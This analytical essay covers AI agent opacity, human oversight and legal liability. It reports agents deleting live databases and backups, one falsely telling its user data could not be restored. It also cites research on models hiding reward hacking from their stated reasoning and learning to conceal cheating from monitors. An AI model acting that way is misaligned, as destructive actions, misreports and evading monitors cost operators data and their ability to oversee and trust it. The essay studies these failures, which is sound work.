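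The program itself had two other faults. It gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words. It also asked the model whether the department's own staff could easily do the work, but supplied no information about what those staff could do, which a human expert would also have needed to answer the question.

ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts on the list that the department had since cancelled. One was for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. The department defended its process, saying its staff had reviewed the contracts. ProPublica reported that some staff had only hours to argue for keeping a contract. People outside the department don't know how many contracts it would have cancelled without the list, so they can't work out how much harm the program did to contractors or patients.

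The model's opacity was part of the problem: if it labelled one maintenance contract "munchable" but not a similar one, nobody could reliably say why. But a reviewer could have caught the worst errors by reading the program, looking up the prices or opening the whole contract. It would take experiments on human supervision to tell whether a reviewer with a few hours and a long list of contracts would have done so.

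### Amazon's outage and the question of blame

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, allowed the company's coding agent, Kiro, to make changes to a live system. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a service for 13 hours. According to The Standard's summary of the report, the Financial Times relied on people familiar with the matter and described two outages involving AI tools.

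Amazon published a rebuttal attributing the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said that only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, had failed, in one of the company's 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. According to The Decoder, Amazon called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence" and said the second incident had not affected any service that customers use.

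Both accounts of the cause may be true. Kiro asks for permission before acting unless someone changes its settings, and an Amazon spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". This explains how the agent could delete the environment, but not why it did. As Amazon says, a person or an ordinary script with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but a script deletes an environment only if someone has written that command, and the engineer apparently had not asked for a deletion.

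Amazon has since required peer review before anyone gets access to live systems. This is a sensible precaution whichever account is right, because it limits an agent's actions without requiring anyone to predict them. Amazon has not published the agent's log, so outsiders cannot check whether the deletion was a reasonable response to the task or a serious misjudgement.

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The company was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task, the agent, which had access to the live system, deleted the data with one command to the company's cloud provider, Railway. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the service was down for 30 hours. The founder, Jer Crane, had a well-regarded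 model and a widely used tool, and he blamed "systemic failures" that went beyond a single mistaken command.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had skipped basic checks, assumed the wrong environment and guessed, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. This explanation is plausible, but anyone could have given the same one after reading the log.

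In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted live data belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin and then told him that he could not restore it. Lemkin restored it by hand, according to Fortune (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and introduced automatic separation of test and live databases.

### How much opacity explains

The table compares the eight main cases.

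| Case | Kind of rule | How fast | Who bore the loss | Is the reasoning known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | Written | About 20 minutes of selling | Investors whose trades stood | Yes, after months |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Written | 45 minutes | Mainly Knight, over $460 million | Yes |
| Quoine v B2C2, 2017 | Written | Six days unnoticed, then 13 trades | Quoine, amount left to a later hearing | Yes |
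| Moffatt v Air Canada, 2022 | Not disclosed | One answer | Air Canada, C$812 | Not disclosed |
| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | Written | Over four years | Some 433,000 people, then taxpayers | Yes, from the start |
| Veterans Affairs, 2025 | Learned | First version written in a day | Contractors, possibly patients | No, but the worst errors are traceable |
| Amazon, 2025 | Learned | 13 hours, as reported | Amazon, possibly some customers | Not published |
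| PocketOS, 2026 | Learned | Nine seconds, then a 30-hour outage | PocketOS and its customers | Only the agent's own account |

In three of the eight cases, nobody has publicly recovered the model's reasoning: Veterans Affairs, Amazon and PocketOS. Air Canada's chatbot might be a fourth. No independent investigator has tried and failed to recover the reasoning in any of the three, so they are weak evidence that it could not be recovered. The operators could also have prevented most of the harm without knowing the reasoning, by looking up contract prices, restricting permissions or keeping a backup where the agent could not delete it.

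I think opacity mattered less than ordinary carelessness in these cases, but they are a poor test of the more worrying possibility that an opaque system could fail without anyone noticing. People discover a deleted database within minutes. If a purchasing agent systematically favoured one supplier for reasons nobody could trace, its operator might never find out. Similarly, ProPublica could investigate the contracts that the model at Veterans Affairs flagged, but nobody had a reason to complain about the wasteful ones it failed to flag.

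Many failures that people do notice never reach a court or a newspaper. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, on a law journal's website, describes a customer who got a shop's chatbot to issue an 80% discount code and then placed a large order. The owner refunded the deposit and cancelled the order, so no judge had to decide whether the code was binding. Companies have good reason to settle such disputes quietly. Amazon's interruption became public only because insiders talked to a reporter.

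The number of reported failures is also not enough to estimate how often AI agents fail. Suppose a company's agents make 500,000 changes to live systems in a year and cause ten outages, while its engineers make 20,000 changes and cause two. The agents cause five times as many outages, but their failure rate is only a fifth of the engineers', at one in 50,000 changes compared with one in 10,000. Newspapers are also more likely to cover the agents' outages. Even comparing the rates would be misleading if the engineers kept the hardest changes for themselves.

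Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. It is one of the few organisations that could test this properly, because it should have records of how many changes agents and people made and how many of each it had to undo, but it has not published those figures.

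## Surveys and experiments on how well people understand and supervise AI

The staff who reviewed contracts at Veterans Affairs could have caught the model's worst errors by opening the documents. Whether reviewers make such checks depends on how well they understand the system, how much time they have and whether they are still paying attention. Surveys give a rough idea of what companies understand. Usage records and experiments are better evidence about attention, and much of it is discouraging.

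### What financial firms report

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have surveyed UK financial firms about AI four times since 2019. The third survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), received responses from 118 firms. Among firms that used AI or planned to within three years, 34% reported "complete understanding" of the AI technologies in their operations, whether built or bought, and 46% reported "partial understanding". Firms attributed the lack of complete understanding largely to models they had bought.

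"Complete understanding" can mean several things. Of the firms using AI, 64% used Shapley values, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs behind it. Suppose a model puts a typical loan applicant's risk of default at 10%. A low income alone raises it to 14%, a new job alone raises it to 12%, and the two together raise it to 24%. The low income adds 4 points if we count it first and 12 if we count it second, so its Shapley value is the average, 8. The new job's value is 6. A bank might infer that this applicant's predicted risk would be 6 points lower with a long-held job, but it would be 10 points lower, falling from 24% to 14%. The bank would have a correct breakdown of the prediction but be wrong about what would change it, and Brunnermeier's definition of understanding covers that kind of question.

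The fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out in October. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% claimed it for systems from outside suppliers. To manage those outside systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and on contract terms. Outside systems made up 53% of the systems that firms rated most important, up from 35% in 2024. The surveys can't show whether understanding has improved since 2024, because they reported it differently and covered different firms.

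The 2026 survey also asked about AI agents in its full version, which 105 of the 196 responding firms completed. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of those 105 firms had deployed agents, mostly to support human decisions. Some 46% had agents that could act within fixed rules, and 22% had agents that needed a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had given agents broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as executing trades or starting payments.

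Of these firms, 94% had a company-wide AI policy, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring. I give more weight to the monitoring figure, since a firm can write a policy once and then ignore it.

Financial firms elsewhere have similar worries. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) surveyed 628 organisations, including 130 central banks and other regulators. 55% of industry respondents counted loss of human oversight among the top risks, and 56% of regulators counted the opacity of models among them. Established financial institutions worried more about losing oversight than regulators did, possibly because they see more of the daily checking. The survey is less informative about how public bodies supervise their own AI, since 48% of the regulators were still exploring the technology or not using it.

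All of these figures are self-reported, and the UK firms were reporting to their own regulators. Even an honest respondent at a large bank cannot know every system. People also misjudge their own work with AI. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them faster, although they took 19% longer. In another, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to think it was secure. A survey could test understanding more directly by asking a firm's risk team to predict what the system will do in each of 20 new cases.

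### Approving without reading

Programmers have more experience supervising AI agents than most people. A coding agent may stop to ask permission to run a command, read a file or install a program. These actions can do harm that isn't visible in the finished code, such as deleting data or exposing a password.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who knew of none. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, so this difference doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless.

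The sample is not representative. The researchers recruited through social media and a paid survey site, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing rushed, duplicate and otherwise suspect ones. In five of the rejected submissions, the respondent identified itself as a bot or language model.

Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry.

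Usage records from Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, avoid the problems of self-report. New users automatically approve every action in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. By their 750th session, the figure is over 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Some of this increase may come from the product's settings. Anthropic points out in its study, reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, so users who always wanted the agent to work more independently have to change the setting.

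Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, at a rate of around 9% compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions, according to a summary on the site jc-aiwiki. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This can work well if the user is paying attention and the agent's mistakes take a while to do damage. It would not have helped PocketOS, whose agent deleted the database in nine seconds.

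Resilient Cyber also cites a 93% approval rate for agents' requests. Such figures are weak evidence of rubber-stamping, though people often treat them as proof. If one request in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests, only one percentage point less than a reviewer who approves everything unread. To tell the two apart, an operator would have to plant harmful requests and count how many the reviewer rejects.

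*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had turned on a mode that allows every action without asking, often called "YOLO mode" (for "you only live once"). These users accepted the risk because the alternative was to answer hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31 cases, the approval request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Because the reports cover only failures, they can't show how risky automatic approval is.

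*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests making uninformative requests clearer by showing whether the user could undo the action, so that deleting a temporary file no longer looks like deleting the only copy of a database. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents that have firm limits, or whose actions people can observe or reverse.

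### Undue trust in a machine's advice

Careless approval is one form of automation bias, which means trusting a machine's advice more than it deserves. Psychologists studied it long before language models. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students watch gauges and do other tasks in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that usually pointed out important events. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though the gauges showed it was wrong.

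Expertise reduces people's tendency to follow wrong AI suggestions but does not remove it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who classified breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified about 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the least experienced fell from about 80% to about 20%.

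Some deference is reasonable, however. Suppose an agent makes the right yes-or-no decision 99% of the time, a reviewer does so 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. In 1,000 decisions, they will disagree about 108 times. The agent will be right in 99 of those cases and the reviewer in nine, so a reviewer who always overrules the agent would do far more harm than good. A reviewer who learns this from experience will stop overruling the agent, and will then catch none of its ten mistakes. As agents improve, reviewers without better information become less useful, even if they stay alert.

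A reviewer is more useful when they have information the agent lacks, such as what a supplier said on the phone or what is planned for next month. The radiologists in the mammography study saw the same scan that the supposed AI had assessed.

### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not describe the calculation that produced the answer. Brunnermeier therefore recommends that reviewers check it by varying the inputs, testing the model's behaviour or examining its internal workings.

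Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning is accurate by asking it the same question twice, the second time with a hint. If the model switches to the answer in the hint, the hint probably caused the change, and the stated reasoning should mention the hint. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in about 39%.

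The researchers also trained a model on tasks with a flaw that let it earn full marks for wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the tasks it mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of its explanations.

These tests show that a fluent explanation can omit the deciding factor. The models tested are several generations old, so the percentages don't measure how often a model of late 2026 would leave out its real reasons, but an operator can run the same kind of test on its own agent. If a purchasing agent says it chose a vendor for its price and security record, the operator can rerun the request with the vendors listed in a different order. If the agent then chooses whichever vendor now comes first and gives the same kind of reasons, its explanation left out the effect of the list order.

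A model's stated reasoning can still help catch misconduct. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that a second model caught far more cheating on programming tasks when it could read the first model's reasoning as well as its actions. But when they penalised the first model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to cheat without revealing the intention. Reviewers therefore have good reason to investigate a suspicious explanation, but should not take an innocent one as proof that the model behaved properly.

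### The authorization dilemma

Requiring a person to approve large or risky actions is the obvious way to keep control of an agent. Brunnermeier considers this safeguard for trading programs that might exceed their mandates, and sees a difficult trade-off in where to set the threshold for approval. If it is too high, important actions go unchecked, but if it is too low, reviewers get so many requests that they start approving them without scrutiny.

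An example with invented numbers shows how a stricter rule can give weaker protection. An operator's agents take 1,000 actions a day, of which ten are harmful, and one reviewer has 100 minutes to check them. At first, only the 20 largest actions need approval, so the reviewer can spend five minutes on each. Four of these 20 are harmful, and a careful check catches 80% of those four, or 3.2 a day on average.

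After a costly mistake, the operator lowers the threshold so that 500 actions a day need approval. The reviewer now has 12 seconds for each. These 500 include nine of the day's ten harmful actions, but at this speed the reviewer catches only 10% of the nine, or 0.9 a day. The number of harmful actions that get through rises from 6.8 to 9.1 a day.

The high threshold works better here because harm is concentrated in the large actions. If the ten harmful actions were spread evenly over all 1,000, the 20 largest would contain 0.2 of them on average, and careful review would catch only 0.16 a day, while glancing at 500 would catch 0.5. So an operator has to know where harm is likely before choosing a threshold. Size is a poor guide if the worst risks come from small actions that nobody can undo. Opacity makes the choice harder, because an operator who can't predict an agent's behavior is also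 less able to predict which of its actions will go wrong.

Brunnermeier thinks the deeper problem is that approval assumes the reviewer understands what the agent proposes. If no human can explain the action, the reviewer approves it blindly, and the operator gains someone to hold liable but no more control. In the example, if the reviewer could recognise only 10% of the harmful large actions even after five minutes, they would approve an average of 3.6 of the four each day.

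I think this is right about some actions but too pessimistic about others. A reviewer needs to understand what an action will do, which is often easier than understanding why the agent proposed it. Deleting a company's live database is a bad idea whatever the agent's reasons, so any engineer who sees that a request would do this can refuse it. The dilemma is most serious when an action's merit depends on the reasoning behind it, as with a large trade based on a pattern that no human can see. The reviewer can check whether the firm could afford the loss, but not whether the trade is good.

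Making reviewers liable could also restore some control indirectly, because a person who must answer for a mistake has a reason to reject requests that are hard to follow, or to ask for fewer of them. This works only if the employer lets the reviewer slow the agent down.

### What the EU requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Suppliers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

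The Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The high-risk list includes hiring, assessing whether individuals can repay loans and deciding who receives public benefits. An agent that buys software or trades shares for a company would generally not be on it. Robodebt's purpose is on the list, but the Act might not have covered such a system at all, because its definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people.

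The article was originally due to apply to the listed uses from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone this to December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts, the new date is August 2, 2028.

The requirements partly match the research, since they recognise that a person who merely sits in front of a system may not be supervising it. But they concern what overseers are able to do, and the experiments suggest that able people still miss errors. The radiologists, for example, were competent, could see the scan and had the authority to ignore the suggestion.

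### Supervising by results

People supervise many things without understanding how they work. A restaurant owner can judge an accountant by whether the tax office raises objections, and patients took aspirin for 70 years before anyone could explain how it worked. On this view, an operator needs to know whether an AI agent gets good results but doesn't need to understand its reasoning.

The argument is strong when results arrive often and quickly, and when the operator can undo the bad ones. An agent that orders printer paper meets these conditions, because if it orders the wrong size, someone will notice within days and send the paper back.

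A good record takes longer to build when results arrive less often. An operator that has seen 300 independent outcomes without a failure can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. An agent that places 300 orders a day can produce that record in a day, but one that signs 12 supply contracts a year needs 25 years. The record loses much of its value when the developer updates the model or a counterparty discovers a weakness nobody had exploited before.

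Slow results make supervision difficult even when there are many of them. A purchasing agent could accept the same faulty liability clause in hundreds of contracts before the first dispute reveals the problem. A good record also offers little assurance when a single failure would be irreversible. An agent with access to a company's only backup could work perfectly for a year and then destroy the business with one command, so the operator has to restrict in advance what the agent can do.

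Companies also need to tell good results from bad ones. In the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 55% of industry respondents found it difficult to measure the value of their AI, as did 76% of large financial institutions. A firm that cannot tell whether a system is worth its cost will probably also struggle to notice when it gets slightly worse.

Supervisors don't always see the results they need to judge an AI system. A lender, for example, sees which borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants its system rejected would have repaid. The system could turn away thousands of reliable customers and still have an excellent record on the loans it approved. The lender could check for this by making small loans to a random sample of rejected applicants, if it is willing to bear the losses.

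## Legal proposals: who answers for what an AI agent does

Even careful supervisors miss some bad deals, and then the law has to determine who pays. It is fairly settled that operators are responsible for the ordinary contracts their AI agents agree to. The law is less clear about acts that nobody foresaw, decisions by public bodies, and agents whose operators cannot cover the loss.

### Contracts that nobody read

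Nearly all US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. The act defines an electronic agent as any program that someone uses to start actions or respond to messages without a person's review, which is broad enough to include a language model.

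The official comments on UETA treat such a program as a tool and hold whoever uses it responsible for the results. So if a company's purchasing agent accepts a vendor's terms on AWS Marketplace, the company has a contract even if no employee read the terms.

In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can choose to enact. It contains a rule of attribution, which determines whose act an automated system's conduct counts as. Unless the parties have agreed on another method, an act is attributed to the person who uses the system to perform it.

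Neither text requires anyone to explain the agent's decision. The operator bears the loss from a bad bargain, which is reasonable because the operator chose the agent and could have limited its authority.

### Acts that nobody foresaw

Suppose an AI purchasing agent agrees to pay $500 for a box of paper that normally costs $40. If a human buyer had misread the price, a court might undo the sale because the seller should have noticed the mistake. With an AI agent, it is harder to say who was mistaken, because no one at the buyer's company had any belief about the price.

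Under the UNCITRAL model law, the seller cannot rely on the agent's act if the operator could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the operator did not expect it. The buyer could probably get out of the $500 deal but not a deal at $44. A court can apply this test without looking inside the agent, much as the dissenting judge in the Quoine case would have done. The test is harder to apply when the seller also uses an agent, because the court must decide what a seller who saw nothing should have known.

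Under a narrower UETA rule, an individual who makes an error while dealing with a program can sometimes undo it if the program gave no chance to correct it. This helps a customer who types 100 instead of 10, but not an operator whose agent makes the same mistake.

The law on harm outside a contract is less settled because, as Hadfield warned, courts may struggle to hold an operator liable for conduct that nobody foresaw. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, treat the problem as one of principals and agents. That approach works best when it is clear who delegated what. If one company supplies the model, another builds the agent and a third deploys it, each can blame the others.

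Kolt (2026) argues in the published version of *Governing AI Agents* that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all fail when agents make decisions that nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. Desai and Riedl (2026) are more optimistic and look to software design to solve the problems that agency law identifies. They think client-server systems, in which one program has to send its requests to another, address several of these problems, arguably better than the law disciplines a human agent.

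Their argument is convincing for limits that a program can check, such as a spending cap. But a payment server cannot check whether a price below the cap was fair, so a court would still have to deal with losses from unfair prices.

### Reasons from public bodies

Public bodies often have to explain their decisions, while a private company can usually refuse a supplier without saying why. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights obliges the Union's administration to give reasons for its decisions. In the United States, courts can set aside a federal agency's decision if it is arbitrary. They generally judge the reasons the agency gave at the time, not ones its lawyers thought of later.

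A language model can write a fluent justification in seconds, which makes the duty to give reasons easy to meet on paper, but the justification may leave out whatever determined the result. Courts mainly check whether the stated reasons are lawful, fit the evidence and support the decision, and the law has never required a complete account of an official's thinking. An official who reads the file and adopts reasons that pass those checks can satisfy the duty, even if an AI system first suggested the outcome.

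This does not help when the official adopts the reasons without reading them. It also does not help much when a system picks 500 people out of 100,000 for investigation, because someone on the list may have a file that looks like thousands of others.

Judges have sometimes refused to accept a result that nobody can check. Houston's school district used software to score teachers by their students' test results, and the vendor kept its method secret, so teachers could not check their scores for errors. In 2017 a federal court in Texas let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial, and the district later settled. Disclosing the method could have solved the problem in that case, but disclosure would help a teacher scored by a language model much less.

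Reasons are useful only if the person can act on them. Robodebt's formula was simple, but the scheme continued for years after a tribunal member had found that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The US government can usually end a contract for its own convenience, so even a perfect explanation of the word "munchable" would have given the contractors on the Veterans Affairs list little to challenge. Even a successful challenge often only makes the agency decide again, so the person still suffers from the delay.

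### A company with an AI agent as its manager

Delaware is considering a new kind of legal entity for AI agents, the artificial intelligence company (AIC). The state is the legal home of more than two million businesses, so other states may copy what it does. A state committee proposed the text, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), which is dated June 2, 2026. No legislator had introduced it by November 19, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026).

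An AIC has exactly one member, who owns it, and an AI agent as its manager. The AIC can own property, sue and be sued, and may pursue any lawful purpose except banking. The agent must document every action it takes in a signed record, and the operating agreement must summarise the agent's structure, abilities and training.

The AIC would exist inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which firms may run tests under relaxed rules. The sandbox lasts 30 months and each test can last at most 24, so a firm admitted after the sixth month would get less than 24 months. Firms can ask for exemptions from particular state rules, but any agency that enforces a rule can veto an exemption from it. Criminal and consumer protection laws still apply.

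Before dealing with anyone, the AIC must disclose its member's identity, the test's end date, where to complain, and that Delaware does not endorse the test. If the state has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, it can suspend the AIC immediately. Each applicant must also swear that it can shut the agent down.

The draft is narrower than much of the commentary suggests. An AIC may test its business only with a "counterparty", which must be an entity, and the draft's definition of an entity excludes individuals. Quinn introduces the proposal with Luna, the agent that runs Andon Market, but under this wording an AIC could not sell to individual shoppers. The applicant must also be an entity, although the chapter on AICs would otherwise allow an individual to be the member. Either restriction could be a drafting error, since the required disclosures include instructions for counterparties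 on reporting consumer protection problems.

The signed records would show investigators what an agent did, but not why. The draft also doesn't expressly require anyone to preserve the model, and its developer may have withdrawn it by the time of a lawsuit. Participants must keep records for only two years after leaving the sandbox, but claimants can bring some claims against a dissolved AIC up to three years after it publishes notice of its dissolution. A participant could therefore lawfully delete the records before the deadline for suing.

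Outsiders would see even less. Quinn points out that the draft exempts many records from Delaware's freedom of information law. A firm that wanted to know whether an AIC had already failed other customers could not use that law to obtain the reports the AIC had submitted. The committee's decision to admit an applicant, even a company run by an opaque agent, also could not be appealed to a court.

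### Presumed knowledge and presumed intent

Fraud, mistake and many other legal issues depend on what someone knew or intended. Section 81-103 of the draft sets two presumptions about this for AI agents. The agent and the AIC are presumed to know any fact that the agent holds or "can derive from" its structure, abilities and training. The agent is also presumed to have intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person could reasonably have foreseen.

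A court would not have to find a belief among the model's hundreds of billions of parameters. If an AIC's agent offered a contract for onions at a future price, as the manager in Anthropic's office shop did, the AIC could hardly claim not to know about a law against such contracts, because the model had probably learned about it in training. This standard is strict, but it gives the AIC a reason to have someone check unusual contracts.

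However, the presumption about knowledge has no obvious limit. A capable model could derive a great many facts with enough computing time, and the draft does not mention time or cost. A litigant could question the model to try to prove that it could have derived a particular fact, but the answer may depend on the wording. A hint in the question could lead the model to a fact it would never have considered during the deal.

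The rule could also hurt a defrauded AIC. If a seller lies about what a machine can do, and the agent could have worked out the truth from its training, the seller might argue that the AIC knew the truth and so did not rely on the lie. If that argument succeeded, a better model would give its owner less protection against fraud.

The presumption about intent is also too narrow, because it misses the case that matters most for opaque agents. It covers consequences that a prudent human would foresee, but a trading agent might find a strategy whose effects no human would foresee, as AlphaGo did with its thirty-seventh move. The AIC might be presumed to know those effects if the agent could derive them, but not to have intended them.

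Neither presumption applies to the member, so a court could find that an AIC knowingly deceived a supplier and still find that its owner knew nothing.

### A claim for $2 million

The draft protects the member from the AIC's debts, and the protection depends partly on whether the AIC is "adequately capitalized". The AIC must be able to stay in business, pay its debts on time and have enough capital for its line of work. In addition, it must pass two numerical tests:

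- total assets > total liabilities + minimum capital;
- cash and similar holdings ≥ minimum capital.

Delaware's Secretary of State sets the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. Suppose it is $0.5 million, and an AIC that meets the other conditions has assets of $1.3 million, including $0.6 million in cash, and debts of $0.7 million. It passes the first test because its assets exceed its debts plus the minimum, which total $1.2 million, and the second because its cash exceeds the minimum.

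The agent then signs a bad contract that leaves the AIC owing another $2 million. Its debts are now $2.7 million, and its $1.3 million in assets covers about 48 cents of each dollar owed. The creditors lose $1.4 million in total. If they all rank equally, about $360,000 of that loss falls on the earlier creditors, who had nothing to do with the contract.

Section 81-303 appears to leave the loss there. It makes the debt solely the AIC's, and the member is not liable for it "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely for being the member. The AIC also had adequate capital when the agent signed, so the claimant could not argue that the AIC was merely the member's instrument or agent. The member would lose only the $0.6 million by which the AIC's assets had exceeded its debts. The exceptions are fraud, wilful lawbreaking by the member, and business outside the AIC's stated purpose.

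Sections 81-402 and 81-403 support the opposite reading. The member "must make additional capital contributions as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized" and is liable to the AIC for them, and a creditor can sue the member for them on the AIC's behalf. After the bad contract, the AIC needs assets of more than 2.7 + 0.5 = $3.2 million, so the member would have to add just over $1.9 million. The creditors would then be paid in full, and about $0.5 million would remain for the member. On this reading, the member bears the whole $1.4 million shortfall, and the shield provides almost no protection.

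The text supports both readings. The shield covers the AIC's debts to outsiders, while the duty to top up is a separate debt that the member owes to the AIC, so a court could enforce both sections as written. But a shield that depends on the AIC's capital at the time of the act would have little purpose if the member always had to make up later losses. The stated aim of the drafter, corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, also favours the shield. He told Spotlight Delaware that owners form such an entity so that they "are not automatically liable" for its debts.

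The uncertainty would matter before any court ruled on the $2 million claim, because the first test counts contingent liabilities, which are debts that depend on a future event. If the AIC gave the claim a 40% chance of success and valued it at $0.8 million, its liabilities would be $1.5 million and the member would have to add just over $0.7 million.

Another section compounds the problem by requiring the AIC to reimburse its member for sums the member pays in a lawsuit because of being the member. It makes exceptions for certain breaches of duty, but not for failing to top up the AIC's funds. If the section is read literally, a creditor could force the member to pay $1.9 million into the AIC, which would then owe the member the same amount. A court would probably reject this reading, but the legislature could easily rule it out.

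The duty to top up also protects creditors only if the member can pay. The applicant has to prove that it is adequately capitalized when it applies, but the draft does not clearly require it to remain so. A large company could set up a small subsidiary to serve as the member. If the subsidiary had no money left when a claim arrived, the creditors would not be paid, even though they were legally entitled to the money.

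### For and against the shield

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) make the main case for the bill in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. They argue that a ban on companies run by AI would fail, and that a legal identity gives responsibility and damages "a defined target". They expect that without a legal identity, such businesses would move offshore or operate anonymously. The sandbox would also give legislators evidence before they wrote permanent rules.

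The last argument is the strongest, since Andon Labs' trials put small sums at risk and had no independent supervisor. The argument about a target is weaker. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the Delaware committee, told its members that no clear party is accountable when an agent's transaction goes wrong, but UETA already makes the operator accountable for contracts. An operator who wants to stay anonymous is also unlikely to apply to a programme that requires names, capital and an audit.

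Jenkins (2026), in *Alternative Entities*, reports that the law professor Ann Lipton questions whether the AIC would provide the intended protection from liability. Jenkins himself objects to the aim, asking why anyone would want an entity "designed to protect the owners of Skynet from liability", a reference to the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.

Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, considers the shield too generous and insufficiently justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). In October, James Comer, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents on safety assessments and industry's role. He warned that his investigation could lead to federal limits on what states may do.

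How generous the shield is depends on how courts read the duty to top up. An ordinary Delaware limited liability company already protects its owners without requiring minimum capital, and they have no duty to add money unless they agreed to it. If the duty applies after a loss, an AIC's member has less protection than the owner of an ordinary company that uses an AI agent. Few firms would then choose the AIC unless they wanted the exemptions.

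If the shield holds, Baker's criticism is fair, because the owner has too little reason to prevent large losses. Suppose a $50,000 review would cut the chance of the $2 million claim from 5% to 2%. The review would prevent an expected loss of $60,000, which is more than it costs. But the member can lose only $600,000, so the review would save it just $18,000 on average, and it would skip the review. Business partners can protect themselves by asking for a guarantee from the parent company, but a stranger whom the agent harms has no chance to do so.

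Insurance could cover part of the loss. The draft allows, but does not require, an AIC to buy insurance for itself and its member. The D&O Diary's *Brave New World* calls the AIC an entirely new challenge for insurers of directors and officers. Those insurers are used to judging the people who run a company, but an AIC's manager is software.

Delaware has a financial interest in the outcome. Company taxes and fees bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and its Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, told the state's AI Commission that a new entity could be "a huge benefit". Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, so 20,000 of them would increase that income by only 1%. The concentration of roles is more worrying, because the Secretary would chair the sandbox committee, appoint two of its ten voting members, set the minimum capital and administer the programme.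 The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* notes that she presented the plan together with John Nay, whose company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing it.

### A rule that is not in the draft

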